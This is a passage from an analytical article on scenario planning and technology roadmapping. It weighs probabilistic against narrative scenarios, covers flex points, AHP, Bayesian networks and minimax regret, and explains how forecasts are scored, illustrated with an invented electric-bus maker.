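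Verbal estimates can mislead too, which weakens the complaint that numbers are too precise. In 1961, according to Scientific American, the American military gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success, but the report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The landing at the Bay of Pigs failed. British intelligence analysts are now supposed to use "likely" to mean a chance of between 55 and 75 per cent, according to the same article, and that range is wide enough to avoid false precision.

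GBN's supporters also argue that forecasts follow trends and miss the breaks in them. That is true of extrapolation, but an expert can give an oil embargo a probability of 0.05 without relying on a trend. It is harder to say whether that estimate would be any good. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* finds fundamental weaknesses in expert judgement, statistical forecasting, Delphi and prediction markets. It also calls scenario planning problematic for anticipating rare events, so distrust of such forecasts is not by itself a reason to prefer narrative scenarios.

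Teams probably agree more easily that a scenario is plausible than on how probable it is, and that agreement can help them carry out a plan together. But the agreement may mean little, because a manager who gives the scenario a probability of 0.02 and one who gives it 0.40 can both call it plausible. Estimating probabilities can expose that disagreement before the company builds a factory.

### Derbyshire's seven concerns

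The more philosophical case against probabilities draws on the economist George Shackle, who developed *potential surprise theory* as an alternative in the 1940s and 50s. Shackle later wrote to Jefferson of an "essential unity" between these ideas and Shell's scenarios. Derbyshire (2017) argues in *The siren call of probability* that subjective probabilities, which express an expert's degree of belief, have much the same problems as probabilities based on counts of past cases. Roponen and Salo list seven concerns Derbyshire raised and claim that their method addresses the first three "to some extent". They leave the other four to careful elicitation.

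| Concern | The worry | Roponen and Salo's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Probabilities treat the future as settled | One outcome can occur in many scenarios |
| Openness | Nobody can list every outcome in advance | The calculation helps to check the list, and analysts can add to it |
| Additivity | A newly imagined outcome takes probability from the old ones | Analysts can divide old outcomes and keep the earlier judgements |
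| Nonstationarity | The world changes, so old patterns stop holding | Elicitation |
| Crucial decisions | Some decisions happen once and change their own circumstances | Elicitation |
| Aggregation | Combining judgements may distort them | Elicitation |
| Subjectivity | The numbers are opinions | Elicitation |

**Crucial decisions and nonstationarity.** Shackle called a decision *crucial* if making it means the same choice can never be faced again. Shell, for example, could not cut its refining capacity repeatedly to see how often each outcome followed. Such decisions therefore provide no frequencies from which to estimate probabilities. Even where past frequencies exist, they mislead if the process behind them has changed (nonstationarity). Subjective probabilities avoid both problems because a degree of belief needs no repeated trials. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as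 a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, grants that an analyst may assign a subjective probability to a unique event, but replies that the number still reflects only what the analyst knows at present.

A decision that changes its own circumstances also poses little problem for probabilities, as long as planners can foresee the change. The bus maker can estimate the chance of a rival's launch separately for each of its two choices. It can't do this for reactions that nobody has thought of.

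Derbyshire's main example is the British government's response to COVID-19 in early 2020. The government modelled the epidemic before imposing a strict quarantine, using estimates that understated how fast the virus spread, and lost about two weeks. The delay also removed the option of containing the outbreak with little harm. This is evidence against acting on one poor estimate, but less clearly against using probabilities. A wide range for the speed of spread would have included the possibility of a fast epidemic, which was a reason to act sooner.

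The critics' strongest argument concerns additivity, the rule that the probabilities of all the scenarios must sum to 1, when new scenarios can still be added. Suppose the planners give electric, diesel and hydrogen fleets probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 of dominating in 2032. If someone then mentions driverless shuttles and the planners give them 0.20, the other three probabilities must fall, for instance to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. Shackle objected that a new idea does not make the old outcomes any less possible. He was right, but it does make them less likely, because they have another competitor. Derbyshire's practical worry is more serious. Officials may give less attention to a dangerous scenario when its probability is lowered to make room for a new one.

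In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick proposed an "other" category to reserve some probability for outcomes nobody has imagined. People tend to reserve too little. For example, they typically estimate the chance of being delayed tomorrow as lower than the sum of their separate estimates for oversleeping, meeting traffic and running into a friend.

Derbyshire takes another example from Feduzi and Runde. A woman draws balls from an urn that she believes holds only red and black ones, and draws a yellow one. She had given yellow a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so she has to start again with a new list of colours. If she had reserved even 0.001 for "some other colour", drawing the yellow ball would have raised that probability to 1. Almost any reserve would let her learn from a surprise, but how much to spend on preparing for one depends heavily on the reserve's size, which the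 example gives no way to set.

Roponen and Salo admit that their method also needs the full list of outcomes. Their check for completeness works for factors on a numerical scale. In their example of an island's electricity supply, the ranges under 1, 1 to 5 and over 5 terawatt-hours cover every possible level of nuclear output. Adding up the probabilities would not reveal a missing factor, such as an undersea cable to a neighbour.

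Their answer on additivity is better, although it is mostly bookkeeping. If analysts add shuttles as a new factor, each old scenario splits into one with shuttles and one without, and the two parts can add up to the old probability. But the planners arrived at 0.42 for cheap batteries and a ban without thinking of shuttles. If they now give widespread shuttles a probability of 0.10, and in that case would give the combination only 0.20, their estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.40. This change is small, but adding the smartphone would have changed the mobile television managers' estimates almost entirely.

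**Determinism.** Derbyshire, following Shackle, sees the future as something people create by their choices, so no complete list of outcomes exists. Roponen and Salo reply that an outcome can occur in many scenarios, which does not answer this objection. The objection is still weak, because a probability can describe how little the planners know about the cities' choices whether or not those choices are already settled. The point about the incomplete list repeats the openness objection.

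**Aggregation and subjectivity.** Averaging can hide disagreement, as it probably did among the mobile television managers, but analysts can report the separate answers instead. Elicitation helps with both aggregation and subjectivity by recording experts' reasons and testing them on questions with known answers. It helps much less when the world is changing, because an expert's past record is then a weaker guide to the next answer. The charge of subjectivity applies equally to judgments of plausibility and the choice of which four stories to write. Probabilities can at least be checked later. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to each of a hundred unrelated events, about seventy should happen, even if each event is unique.

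Shackle's scheme avoids the additivity problem by measuring disbelief. For each strategy, planners imagine outcomes and rate how much each would surprise them, from 0 for something perfectly possible to, say, 10 for complete astonishment. They then compare strategies by the most striking gain and loss of each, considering both size and surprise. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so planners can add a new outcome without changing the old ratings. However, two contracts with the same possible gain and loss look identical if neither loss would surprise anybody, even if one contract loses money half the time and the other one time in five.

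### The weight of an unweighted scenario

Millett bases his argument for probabilities on more than a hundred scenario projects, most of which used Battelle's cross-impact software, so he has both experience with the method and a stake in it. He claims that assigning probabilities forces teams to consider likely scenarios they find unattractive and to explain judgements that would otherwise stay hidden. Probabilities also show where the most likely future differs from the one the company wants, so managers can ask what would have to happen to bring about the future they want. They are also easier to update than stories when news arrives.

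Probabilities also help planners judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a second battery supplier would cost the bus maker €500,000 to set up and would avert a €40 million loss if the fire happened in the year of the ban. If the chance of that is one in 2,000, the expected loss is €20,000, and the second supplier is poor value on that ground alone. The story of the fire would be just as vivid if the chance were one in 20, but the expected loss would be €2 million.

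Planners who decline to estimate the probability of the fire still have to decide whether to sign with the supplier. If they judge by expected cost, they are treating the fire as more likely than one in 80 if they sign and less likely if they don't. Planners also assign weights when they leave a scenario out of the set, which gives it a weight of zero, or prepare for the worst case regardless of its probability, which gives that case all the weight.

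Defenders of Shell's approach can fairly answer that a company's choice does not show how likely it thinks a scenario is. A cautious company might pay for the supplier even if it thought the chance of needing it was one in 1,000, because a loss of €40 million would put it out of business. The weights also do not matter when one plan is best in every scenario. But when the best plan differs between scenarios, the company has to weigh them somehow, and others cannot challenge the weights unless it states them.

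Millett answers the question in his title with "Yes, when…" and supports using probabilities only when there is enough time and money, the team is comfortable with Bayesian probabilities, the company values quantitative methods, and its managers understand what such numbers can and cannot do. All but the last of these conditions mostly concern whether an organisation will accept the numbers. None requires evidence that the people supplying the probabilities estimate them well, and a company that values quantitative methods may be the most easily misled by bad estimates.

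### Between a number and none

*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* argues for combining the two approaches in a variety of ways instead of choosing between them. Even Derbyshire, in Cambridge Econometrics' *The tyranny of the present and how to avoid it*, grants that probability-based methods "have their place" but objects to relying on them exclusively. Several compromises are possible, and they suit different purposes.

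Ranges suit decisions about money and safety. If the planners can say only that the chance of the fire is between one in 5,000 and one in 500, the expected loss is between €8,000 and €80,000. The second supplier costs more than €80,000, so a more exact figure would not change the decision. When analysts most need to avoid underestimating a danger, they can act on the upper end of the range, as they do with risk bounds.

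Ranking scenarios by likelihood is enough to decide which to study first, but not to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, because the most likely of ten scenarios may still be very unlikely.

Ranking scenarios by the evidence behind them is different from ranking them by probability. In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde retell a thought experiment in which Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and expects it to be close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She would give each player a 0.5 chance of winning in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the first.

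A probability does not show how complete the evidence behind it is, a property Keynes called *weight*. Derbyshire and colleagues propose using weight to choose the two axes of an intuitive-logics matrix. Their invented example is a mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries. For each factor, such as car sales or interest rates in five years' time, the team judges how much evidence is conclusive, how much is incomplete, and how much room there is for forces nobody has thought of. The two factors with the least complete evidence become the axes. This is a sensible way to choose what the scenarios should be about, and better than voting on "uncertainty" without defining it. The ranking is still a rough judgement, since one factor can have both more conclusive evidence and more room for surprises than another. It also doesn't help in comparing costs, because evidence can be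 incomplete for both likely and unlikely events.

*Omitting probabilities* is defensible while a team is still inventing scenarios, when Shell's worry that people lose interest in unlikely futures applies most. The experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues suggests that asking for "surprising" outcomes at this stage works better than asking for "plausible" ones. The team can add probabilities once the list is complete.

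Probabilities suit the single, dated events on a roadmap. "A diesel ban in force in our five largest markets by the end of 2032" will turn out true or false, so planners can revise its probability every year and check their record afterwards. A scenario outline that combines two or three such events can also have a probability, provided that someone has judged how the events depend on one another. The full story adds details, such as a court ruling or a late rival, to help managers imagine the outline, and it should be given to them without a probability of its own.

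## Building scenarios into a roadmap

The bus maker now has scenarios, with a probability of 0.42 for the one it hopes for, but its roadmap still has a single box for the market in 2031–32. Strauss and Radnor argued in 2004 that roadmaps usually assume a straight line or a single scenario, so they are least useful when change is sudden and affects a whole system at once, especially over long periods. They proposed building scenarios into the roadmap and marking the places where the plan may have to change.

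### Flex points and warning signs

Strauss and Radnor called these places *flex points*. Ringland and colleagues describe Strauss and Radnor's proposal as a 14-step process that ends in a roadmap on which managers can see and track each flex point, but they consider it untested in practice.

A flex point is only useful if someone can tell when the plan has reached it. The bus maker therefore needs a *warning sign* for each one, with a date for checking it and a planned action for each possible result.

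| Flex point | Warning sign | Check by | If it appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery price | Two suppliers quote below the agreed price for 2031 | End of 2028 | Start safety tests of the denser pack | Improve the 200 km bus |
| Diesel ban | Three of the five largest markets have passed a ban | End of 2029 | Prepare a production line for the 400 km bus | Limit it to a small series |
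| Grid connection | Operators confirm connection dates for the depots | End of 2030 | Sell the bus with fast depot chargers | Sell it with slow overnight chargers |

The dates follow from the roadmap. If the denser pack needs two years of safety tests and another year of production preparation to be ready in 2032, the company has to start the tests by the beginning of 2029. A fall in battery prices in 2030 would still be good news, but it would come too late to serve as a warning sign for this decision. The cell trials of 2027 have no flex point because they come before any of the signs, so the company has to pay for them in every scenario to keep the long-range bus possible.

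### Scenarios first, then the roadmap

Hussain, Tapinos and Knight, in *Scenario-driven roadmapping for technology foresight* (2017), adopt flex points but object that earlier combinations used only fragments of scenario planning. Among their examples is the undated mobile television roadmap. They put a complete intuitive-logics exercise before the roadmap, which gives eight stages:

1. Agree on the purpose and the time horizon.
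2. List the political, economic, social and technological forces that could shape the future.
3. Rank them by importance and uncertainty, and set a lowest and highest value for the main ones.
4. Choose the scenario themes, usually by crossing two uncertainties, and give each uncertainty a value in every scenario.
5. Check with cross-impact analysis that these values fit together.
6. Write the scenarios as stories.
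7. Fill in the roadmap, with the scenarios as its market layer.
8. Find the flex points by asking what would have to happen for each scenario to come about.

*Surviving and prospering in challenging business environments*, a University of Twente dissertation, gives some support for doing scenario analysis before drawing up the roadmap. It concludes that scenario analysis brings up strategic options that decision makers would otherwise never notice. A company has to find such options before it can put them on a roadmap.

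Hussain and colleagues tried the method with a user group that promoted radio-frequency identification (RFID), tags that identify objects by radio, in the English National Health Service (NHS). The group had influence but neither the authority nor the money to direct the health service. The work took 16 months and centred on three half-day workshops, with interviews before, between and after them. Participants named 37 driving forces and scored each from 1 to 10 for importance and uncertainty. From the top twelve they built five two-by-two matrices, which gave 20 scenarios, and picked three that seemed interesting and challenging:

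- *IT has not saved NHS:* there is little money for new technology, and online patient records are poor.
- *The National Programme for IT worked:* global technology regulation is strong, and everyone uses the same data standards.
- *Great IT, poor public health:* there is plenty of money for new technology, but the population is unhealthy.

Because these scenarios come from different matrices, some can come true together. The first and third exclude each other, since there is little money for new technology in one and plenty in the other. But the second and third could both happen, so a warning sign for one would not be evidence against the other. Hussain and colleagues do not describe a cross-impact check in this case, although their method calls for one.

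They then drew one roadmap for all three scenarios, with columns for years 1, 3 and 10 and for a long-term vision. They used a single roadmap because they see scenarios as plausible images for making sense of the future, not as forecasts that each need a plan. But the roadmap's market row contains only the word "Scenarios", and the entries below it are not labelled by scenario, so a reader who learns that the money has not arrived cannot tell which entries to cross out.

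The group's five flex points would have to supply that information.

| Flex point | Years from the start | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Central funding for IT projects | 0–5 | Yes, in the published budgets |
| No centralised funding | 0–5 | Only when the five years are over |
| No health screening programmes | 0–10 | Only when the ten years are over |
| Screening programmes come too late | 10–50 | No, because "too late" has no date |
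| Inadequate decision makers | 0–5 | No, without an agreed test |

The range "10–50" goes far beyond the group's 15-year horizon and may be a misprint for 10–15. Three of the five describe something that fails to happen, which can be confirmed only at the end of the period. It would help to watch for an earlier sign, such as no budget line in the third year. The list also includes no actions to take, perhaps because the group could not order any.

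Participants liked the exercise. They had felt that the scenarios "were floating" until the roadmap gave them a way to use them. About 12 months after developing the scenarios, the researchers met the participants again, and some said that they now discussed planning horizons and outside uncertainties at work. This is evidence that the method started conversations, but the participants were talking to its inventors, and Hussain and colleagues report no investment that anyone changed because of a flex point.

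### Different methods for different layers

The market row of a roadmap contains mostly forecasts, while the research row contains mostly plans. Lee and Geum (2017) therefore recommend different methods for different rows in *Development of the scenario-based technology roadmap considering layer heterogeneity*. Because a company can't decide what its market will do, they recommend cross-impact analysis to evaluate the possibilities. For products and technologies, which the company can choose to develop, they recommend the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), a decision method that turns comparisons between pairs of options into weights.

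The division is sensible, but the parts it separates can affect each other. If the bus maker orders enough batteries, it may help lower their price, and an AHP exercise that starts from a finished market layer can't include this effect.

Lee and Geum's example is an imaginary company that plans health services on mobile devices, or "u-healthcare" (the u stands for "ubiquitous"). Three experts helped identify seven events and their probabilities, and five experts judged the cross-impacts. The last column shows each event's impact sum (the total support it receives from the other events) in the scenario Lee and Geum chose.

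| Event | Years ahead | Initial probability | Impact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for wearable computers | 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Security problems emerge | 1 | 0.2 | 0 (does not happen) |
| Policy for telemedicine | 3 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Older population grows by more than 10% | 5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Sustainability becomes an issue | 3 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Home networking spreads | 1 | 0.7 | 13 |
| Policy for context-aware services | 3 | 0.7 | 17 |

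Seven events give 128 possible scenarios, and the cross-impact balances program found four that met its strict test of consistency. In two of them, all the events other than security problems happen, and in the other two, none of those events happens. Each pair consists of one scenario with security problems and one without, because no score in the matrix influences whether such problems emerge.

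Lee and Geum chose the scenario with the highest total of impact sums, which was 53. The same scenario with security problems scored 49, because security problems hold back four other events, each with a score of −1. A total of this kind favors scenarios without problems, so it is a poor reason to leave problems out of a plan. The experts' probability of 0.2 for security problems would have been a better reason, but the cross-impact balances method does not use probabilities.

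The choice of scenario looks less secure when its probability is considered. If the events were independent, the chosen scenario would have a probability of about 0.04. Even with the strongest possible links between events, its probability could not exceed 0.40, the probability that sustainability becomes an issue. The matrix also contains three scores of 5 on a scale that ends at 3, but capping them at 3 would lower both totals by 6 and leave the ranking unchanged.

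The market layer of this "scenario-based" roadmap therefore shows only one scenario, the problem Strauss and Radnor had complained about. The scenario in which nothing happens passed the same test, so it would have been worth checking which products would still sell in it.

### Weights for products and services

In AHP, people judge how much more important one item is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme), instead of rating each item alone. Suppose the bus maker compares three research projects by likely profit. It rates the denser battery pack 3 against a fast charger and 5 against a lighter body, and the charger 2 against the body. Each project's score is the cube root of the product of its three comparisons, counting the comparison with itself as 1.

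- Battery pack: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.47
- Charger: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.87
- Lighter body: (1/5 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.46

Dividing by the total of 3.80 gives weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. With three projects, this method gives the same weights as the eigenvector calculation that AHP normally uses. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since 3 × 2 implies that the pack should score 6 against the body instead of 5. A *consistency ratio* compares this inconsistency with that of random answers. Lee and Geum had each expert repeat the comparisons until the ratio was 0.1 or lower.

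The company does this for every criterion, weights the criteria in the same way, and adds up the results. Lee and Geum used twelve criteria, weighted by five experts in product development who had not worked on the scenarios. Market profitability has a weight of 0.24 and research capability 0.22, so these two make up almost half of the total weight.

| Rank | Service | Weight | Product | Weight |
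|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disease prediction | 0.344 | Sensor mobility | 0.372 |
| 2 | Pulse monitoring | 0.206 | Vital-sign sensor | 0.256 |
| 3 | Personal identification | 0.123 | Network optimisation | 0.168 |
| 4 | Location-based care | 0.121 | Smartphone | 0.111 |
| 5 | Home monitoring | 0.094 | Web server | 0.047 |
| 6 | Data processing | 0.063 | Blood-pressure meter | 0.045 |
| 7 | Emergency care | 0.049 | | |

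Lee and Geum assumed a budget for four services and four products, so the top four of each went onto the roadmap. The weights express preference, so a weight of 0.344 does not mean that disease prediction has a 34 per cent chance of success. The weights do not determine the dates either. Disease prediction ranks first in importance but enters the roadmap in year 4, when the sensors and phones it needs should be ready, while pulse monitoring enters in year 2.

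The roadmap contains no response to two of its six market events, the spread of home networking and concern about sustainability. Lee and Geum note this and leave the company to decide whether to respond. Yet home networking has the second-highest impact sum and a probability of 0.7. Home monitoring, the service that would most obviously benefit from it, fell 0.027 short of inclusion in the roadmap. A company using this method should check the finished chart for market events that have no arrow leading to a product.

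AHP also takes a lot of work. Seven services form 21 pairs and six products form 15. An expert who compares every pair on all twelve criteria makes 432 judgements, a burden Lee and Geum list among the method's limits.

### How a delay spreads through the plan

Impact sums and AHP weights don't show how a delay to one box would affect the rest of a roadmap. In *An instrument for scenario-based technology roadmapping*, Lee, Song and Park (2015) argue that earlier scenario-based roadmaps rely on graphical tools alone and so can't help organisations assess how future changes would affect their plans. To assess these effects, they use a Bayesian network in which each box of the roadmap is a node with its own probability table.

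The bus maker's chain from cells to battery pack is a small example, with invented numbers. The new cells have a 0.80 probability of finishing their trials on time in 2028. If they do, the pack has a 0.85 probability of passing its safety tests by 2030; otherwise the probability is 0.10. If the pack passes by then, it has a 0.90 probability of being ready by 2032; otherwise the probability is 0.20.

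| | Before the trials | Cells on time | Cells late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests passed by 2030 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Pack ready by 2032 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

If the cells are delayed in 2028, the company learns four years ahead that its long-range bus will probably not be ready. No arrow runs from the cells to the depot charger, so the charger's probability stays the same and work on it can continue. On an ordinary roadmap, a manager can follow the arrows and see that the pack is affected, but not whether the pack's probability has fallen to 0.6 or to 0.27.

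The probability tables grow quickly as arrows are added. If every box has two states, a box with five incoming arrows needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of states of the boxes that point to it. Ringland and colleagues suspect that the approach takes a lot of time and expertise, which would put off most companies.

Jeong, Jang and Yoon (2021), in *Developing a risk-adaptive technology roadmap using a Bayesian network and topic modeling*, try to reduce the work by starting from text. Their program searches databases of writing about the distant future for topics, identifies risks from the tone of the language, and finds possible responses in words that often appear near the risk words. They then convert an existing roadmap into a Bayesian network, enter the risk events and redraw the roadmap with alternatives beside the main path. They illustrate the method with self-driving cars.

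Analyzing which words occur together in articles makes it easier to notice a risk that nobody in the workshop mentioned. It is a weaker basis for choosing a response, because an article about battery fires, for example, may mention a remedy because it failed.

### Build, pilot or wait

The bus maker eventually has to commit money. It can build a production line for the long-range bus now, run a small pilot with one city, or wait. In the good scenario, batteries are cheap and a diesel ban is in force. The bad scenario covers all other outcomes. The payoffs are invented figures in millions of euros.

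| Action | Good scenario | Bad scenario | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pilot | 5 | −1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

*Regret* is the difference between what an action pays and what the best action would have paid in the same scenario. If the company waits and the good scenario occurs, its regret is the 10 million it could have made by building. Under the *minimax regret* rule, planners choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the pilot. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it suits planners who refuse to assign them.

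If p is the probability of the good scenario, the expected values are:

- Build now: 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6
- Pilot: 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1
- Wait: 0

Building has a higher expected value than the pilot when p is above 0.5, and waiting does when p is below 1/6. At the planners' estimate of 0.42, the pilot is worth 1.52 million, building 0.72 million and waiting nothing. The pilot is therefore the best choice under both expected value and minimax regret at this probability. At 0.70, the company should build, although the pilot would still be the minimax regret choice.

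Adding an option can also change the minimax regret recommendation, even when the new option is not the one recommended. Suppose someone adds a very large factory that pays 14 in the good scenario and −12 in the bad one. The best payoff in the good scenario is now 14, so the maximum regret rises to 9 for the pilot and 14 for waiting. It stays at 6 for building and is 12 for the factory. The rule now recommends building instead of the pilot, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. Planners who use minimax regret should therefore agree on the list of options before they calculate regrets.

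The thresholds of 1/6 and 0.5 also show which flex points are worth having. If batteries become cheap, the probability of the good scenario rises from 0.42 to 0.70, and building is worth 5.2 million. If they stay expensive, the good scenario is impossible and the company should wait. A company that could postpone the decision until it knew the price would expect 0.60 × 5.2, or 3.12 million, compared with 1.52 million for choosing the pilot today. The flex point is therefore worth up to 1.6 million, minus the cost of the delay.

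By the same calculation, the expected value would be 3.72 million if the company first learned whether the cities will ban diesel, so the ban is the more informative sign. But cities may decide too late for the company to react, whereas suppliers quote prices years in advance. A city election that moved the probability only to 0.37 or 0.47 would leave the pilot as the best choice either way, so the bus maker doesn't need a flex point for it.

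### Time, clutter and neglect

Ringland and colleagues criticise the NHS project for taking 16 months, which they say is far beyond the resources and attention span of many organisations. They consider even the three months needed for a Japanese method considerable. Conditions may change before such a project ends. Ringland and colleagues helped to run a one-day workshop for the oil company BP on transport in Europe in 2040, with 16 experts from outside the company's usual networks.

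In the morning, four groups produced four scenarios by combining two questions, whether government is central or local and whether travellers or everybody pays for transport. Each group used a printed template to write a present-day headline that would indicate movement towards its scenario, which is a quick way to collect warning signs. In the afternoon, each group chose the five technologies that mattered most in its scenario. The experts then rated each technology's impact in every scenario from −3 to +3 and its probability from 1 to 3, and identified seven technologies that mattered across the scenarios.

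Ringland and colleagues think the one-day workshop took about 20 per cent of the usual time and produced perhaps 80 per cent of the insights. The 80 per cent figure is an impression, since nobody ran the longer version for comparison. The roadmap template covered only the period around 2040, so the workshop produced a list of technologies to watch that someone still had to place on a time axis.

Clutter is harder to avoid. The bus maker's small roadmap has twelve boxes. Drawing a separate roadmap for each of four scenarios would take 48, and five flex points with two outcomes each could split a single chart into 32 routes. One compromise, suggested by BP's workshop, is to draw the boxes that every scenario needs in full and mark each of the others with the flex point it depends on. Planners should check a technology's rating in each scenario before grouping its box, because a technology that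 is vital in one scenario and harmful in another can have the same average as one that hardly matters in any.

The most common failure is probably that nobody looks at the roadmap again. Hussain and colleagues report that roadmaps often receive little attention after the workshop and that participants find regular updates tiresome. Jeong and colleagues describe conventional roadmaps as made at a single point in time and difficult to revise because they are expensive to assemble. One of the NHS participants said everybody was too busy to return to the roadmap often, but the flex points could prompt them to think about it. Checking three warning signs once a year is also less work than redrawing the roadmap.

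Uncertainty often drops out of a roadmap while people are still making it. Ilevbare's *An Investigation into the Treatment of Uncertainty and Risk in Roadmapping* (2013) found a noticeable lack of attention to both in theory and practice, and proposed a "risk-aware" process that addresses them explicitly. *Agile Roadmapping* (O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston, 2021) reports that government roadmaps rarely state the limits of their data. It suggests using the half-finished chart as a diagnostic tool. The pattern of entries can reveal where the organisers need more evidence or another group of experts, while they still have the time and money to change the scope.

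The benefit of adding scenarios to a roadmap is less certain than the literature suggests. *Foresight and Roadmapping Methodology* (2021), an editorial in the journal *Foresight and STI Governance*, states that scenarios make a roadmap more robust and cites four studies, including the NHS case and the u-healthcare example. Neither of these two measured robustness, since the NHS study recorded participants' opinions of the process and the u-healthcare example used an imaginary company.

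### Software that redraws the future

Companies rarely publish their roadmaps, so it is hard to know how many now use language models to draw or update them. Work published in 2026 describes tools that could do parts of the job.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) argue in *Polyscene* that nobody can repeat a scenario workshop whenever conditions change. Their program generates scenarios by logical search. An analyst writes down the possible events, what each one requires and changes, and the rules that must always hold. In their simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios, one rule is that an embargo lasts only while the cartel is united. The program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events, such as five, can reach, and returns a chain of events leading to each. The analyst can update the starting conditions and run it again. In one application, the starting conditions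 come from ship traffic, an index of supply pressure and news reports, and the scenarios show what a closed shipping route would do to a manufacturer's stock of parts.

The chains are useful for roadmaps because each event in them could serve as a warning sign, unlike the end states of cross-impact balances. But the events have no dates, and the program is designed not to rank scenarios by likelihood and can use only events the analyst thought of. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not have a language model write the stories, and they cite research which found that stories written by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent.

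*RoadMapper* (2026) uses language models to build a different kind of roadmap, a tree of tasks for solving a research problem. Models that received only a prompt lacked specialist knowledge, split the work badly and put steps in an illogical order. The system therefore uses six agents. One writes a draft, another adds knowledge from a library of 8,436 research techniques, two criticise the size and order of the tasks, one revises the draft, and one decides whether the result is good enough. The system raised average scores by more than 8 per cent and took over 84 per cent less time than human experts.

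The scores measure how closely a plan resembles one that experts prepared with the help of dissertations, which report finished research. They do not show whether the plan could guide research that nobody has done yet. The trees also have no dates, markets or scenarios. A system like this could draft the bus maker's research row, including the steps between the cell trials and the safety tests, but the planners would still have to set the battery price at which the company orders those tests.

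## Testing roadmaps and scenarios against what happened

By the end of 2032, the bus maker will know whether batteries became cheap and whether the cities banned diesel. Judging how well its planners foresaw this is harder, and depends on whether they wrote down a probability, a set of possible futures, or a dated plan that the company then worked to carry out.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for a probability is the *Brier score*. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference:

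score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the planners give the ban a probability of 0.7 and it does not come into force, they score 0.49. If it does, they score 0.09. Someone who always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster with an average above 0.25 has done worse than that.

Under this formula, planners get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they think the chance is 0.7 and say so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 0.9 to sound confident, or 0.5 to be safe, it rises to 0.25.

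A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time, and so on for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose 70 out of 100 events happen. Someone who gave all of them 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gave 0.9 to 50 events, of which 45 happened, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 happened, is equally calibrated but has a better score of 0.17, because they could tell some of the likelier events from the rest.

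Few companies make enough forecasts to measure any of this. Out of 20 independent events with a probability of 0.7, 14 should happen, give or take two. If 12 happen, the true probability could easily be 0.7 or 0.5. The bus maker checks three warning signs a year, so it would need seven years to collect 20 results, and results for the same sign in successive years are not independent.

The Brier score for whole scenarios is the sum of the squared differences across all of them. If batteries stay expensive and the ban is postponed, the planners' four joint probabilities score 0.68, against 0.75 for a forecast that gives each scenario 0.25. With 177,147 scenarios, any forecast that spreads the probability widely scores very close to 1, so comparing scores is almost useless. It makes more sense to score the single states and pairs that the experts judged.

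Many public forecasters count hits instead. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them, including the misses, which few forecasters publish. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits (48 per cent), 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Half credit for the partly right ones raises the rate to 57 per cent. But the predictions have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether 48 per cent is excellent, as it would be for unlikely events, or poor, as it would be for near certainties.

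### Scoring a set

Intuitive logics and cross-impact balances produce sets of scenarios without probabilities, so the test is whether the actual outcome fell inside the set. The test must also account for the set's width, because a set that covers every possible outcome would always pass.

The *interval score* is a standard way to score a forecast range for a single quantity. It is the width of the range plus a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the range to the true value. Suppose one planner is 80 per cent sure that battery packs will cost between €80 and €110 per kilowatt-hour in 2032, and another is 80 per cent sure that they will cost between €20 and €300. If the price turns out to be €120, the first planner scores 30 + 100 = 130 and the second scores 280, so the narrow range is the better forecast even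 though it missed. At €150, the first planner would score 430 and the second would still score 280, so the wide range would be better.

The simplest correction for combinations of states is to calculate how often a random set of the same size would have contained the outcome. Two of the eight possible scenarios in the bus maker's matrix are consistent, so if all eight were equally likely, any two would contain the outcome a quarter of the time.

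Researchers have more often examined what scenario sets leave out than whether they contained the outcome. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a European Environment Agency review of 52 studies, describes two examples. In 1999 a US commission on national security, which warned of terrorist attacks on the scale of those in 2001, looked at 20 earlier scenario studies of American security. All of them tended to extrapolate the concerns of the day. Of the 22 scenario studies in the other comparison, eleven included some sharp break with the present. Ten of these came from an intuitive process and none from a model.

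That is awkward for the methods in which a computer goes through every combination, because people mostly give the program states they already expect. The mobile television study, for example, left the smartphone out of its calculation. The intuitive method can also miss developments, since teams that cross two uncertainties tend to reject paradoxical ones as illogical, according to the same review.

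### The semiconductor roadmap

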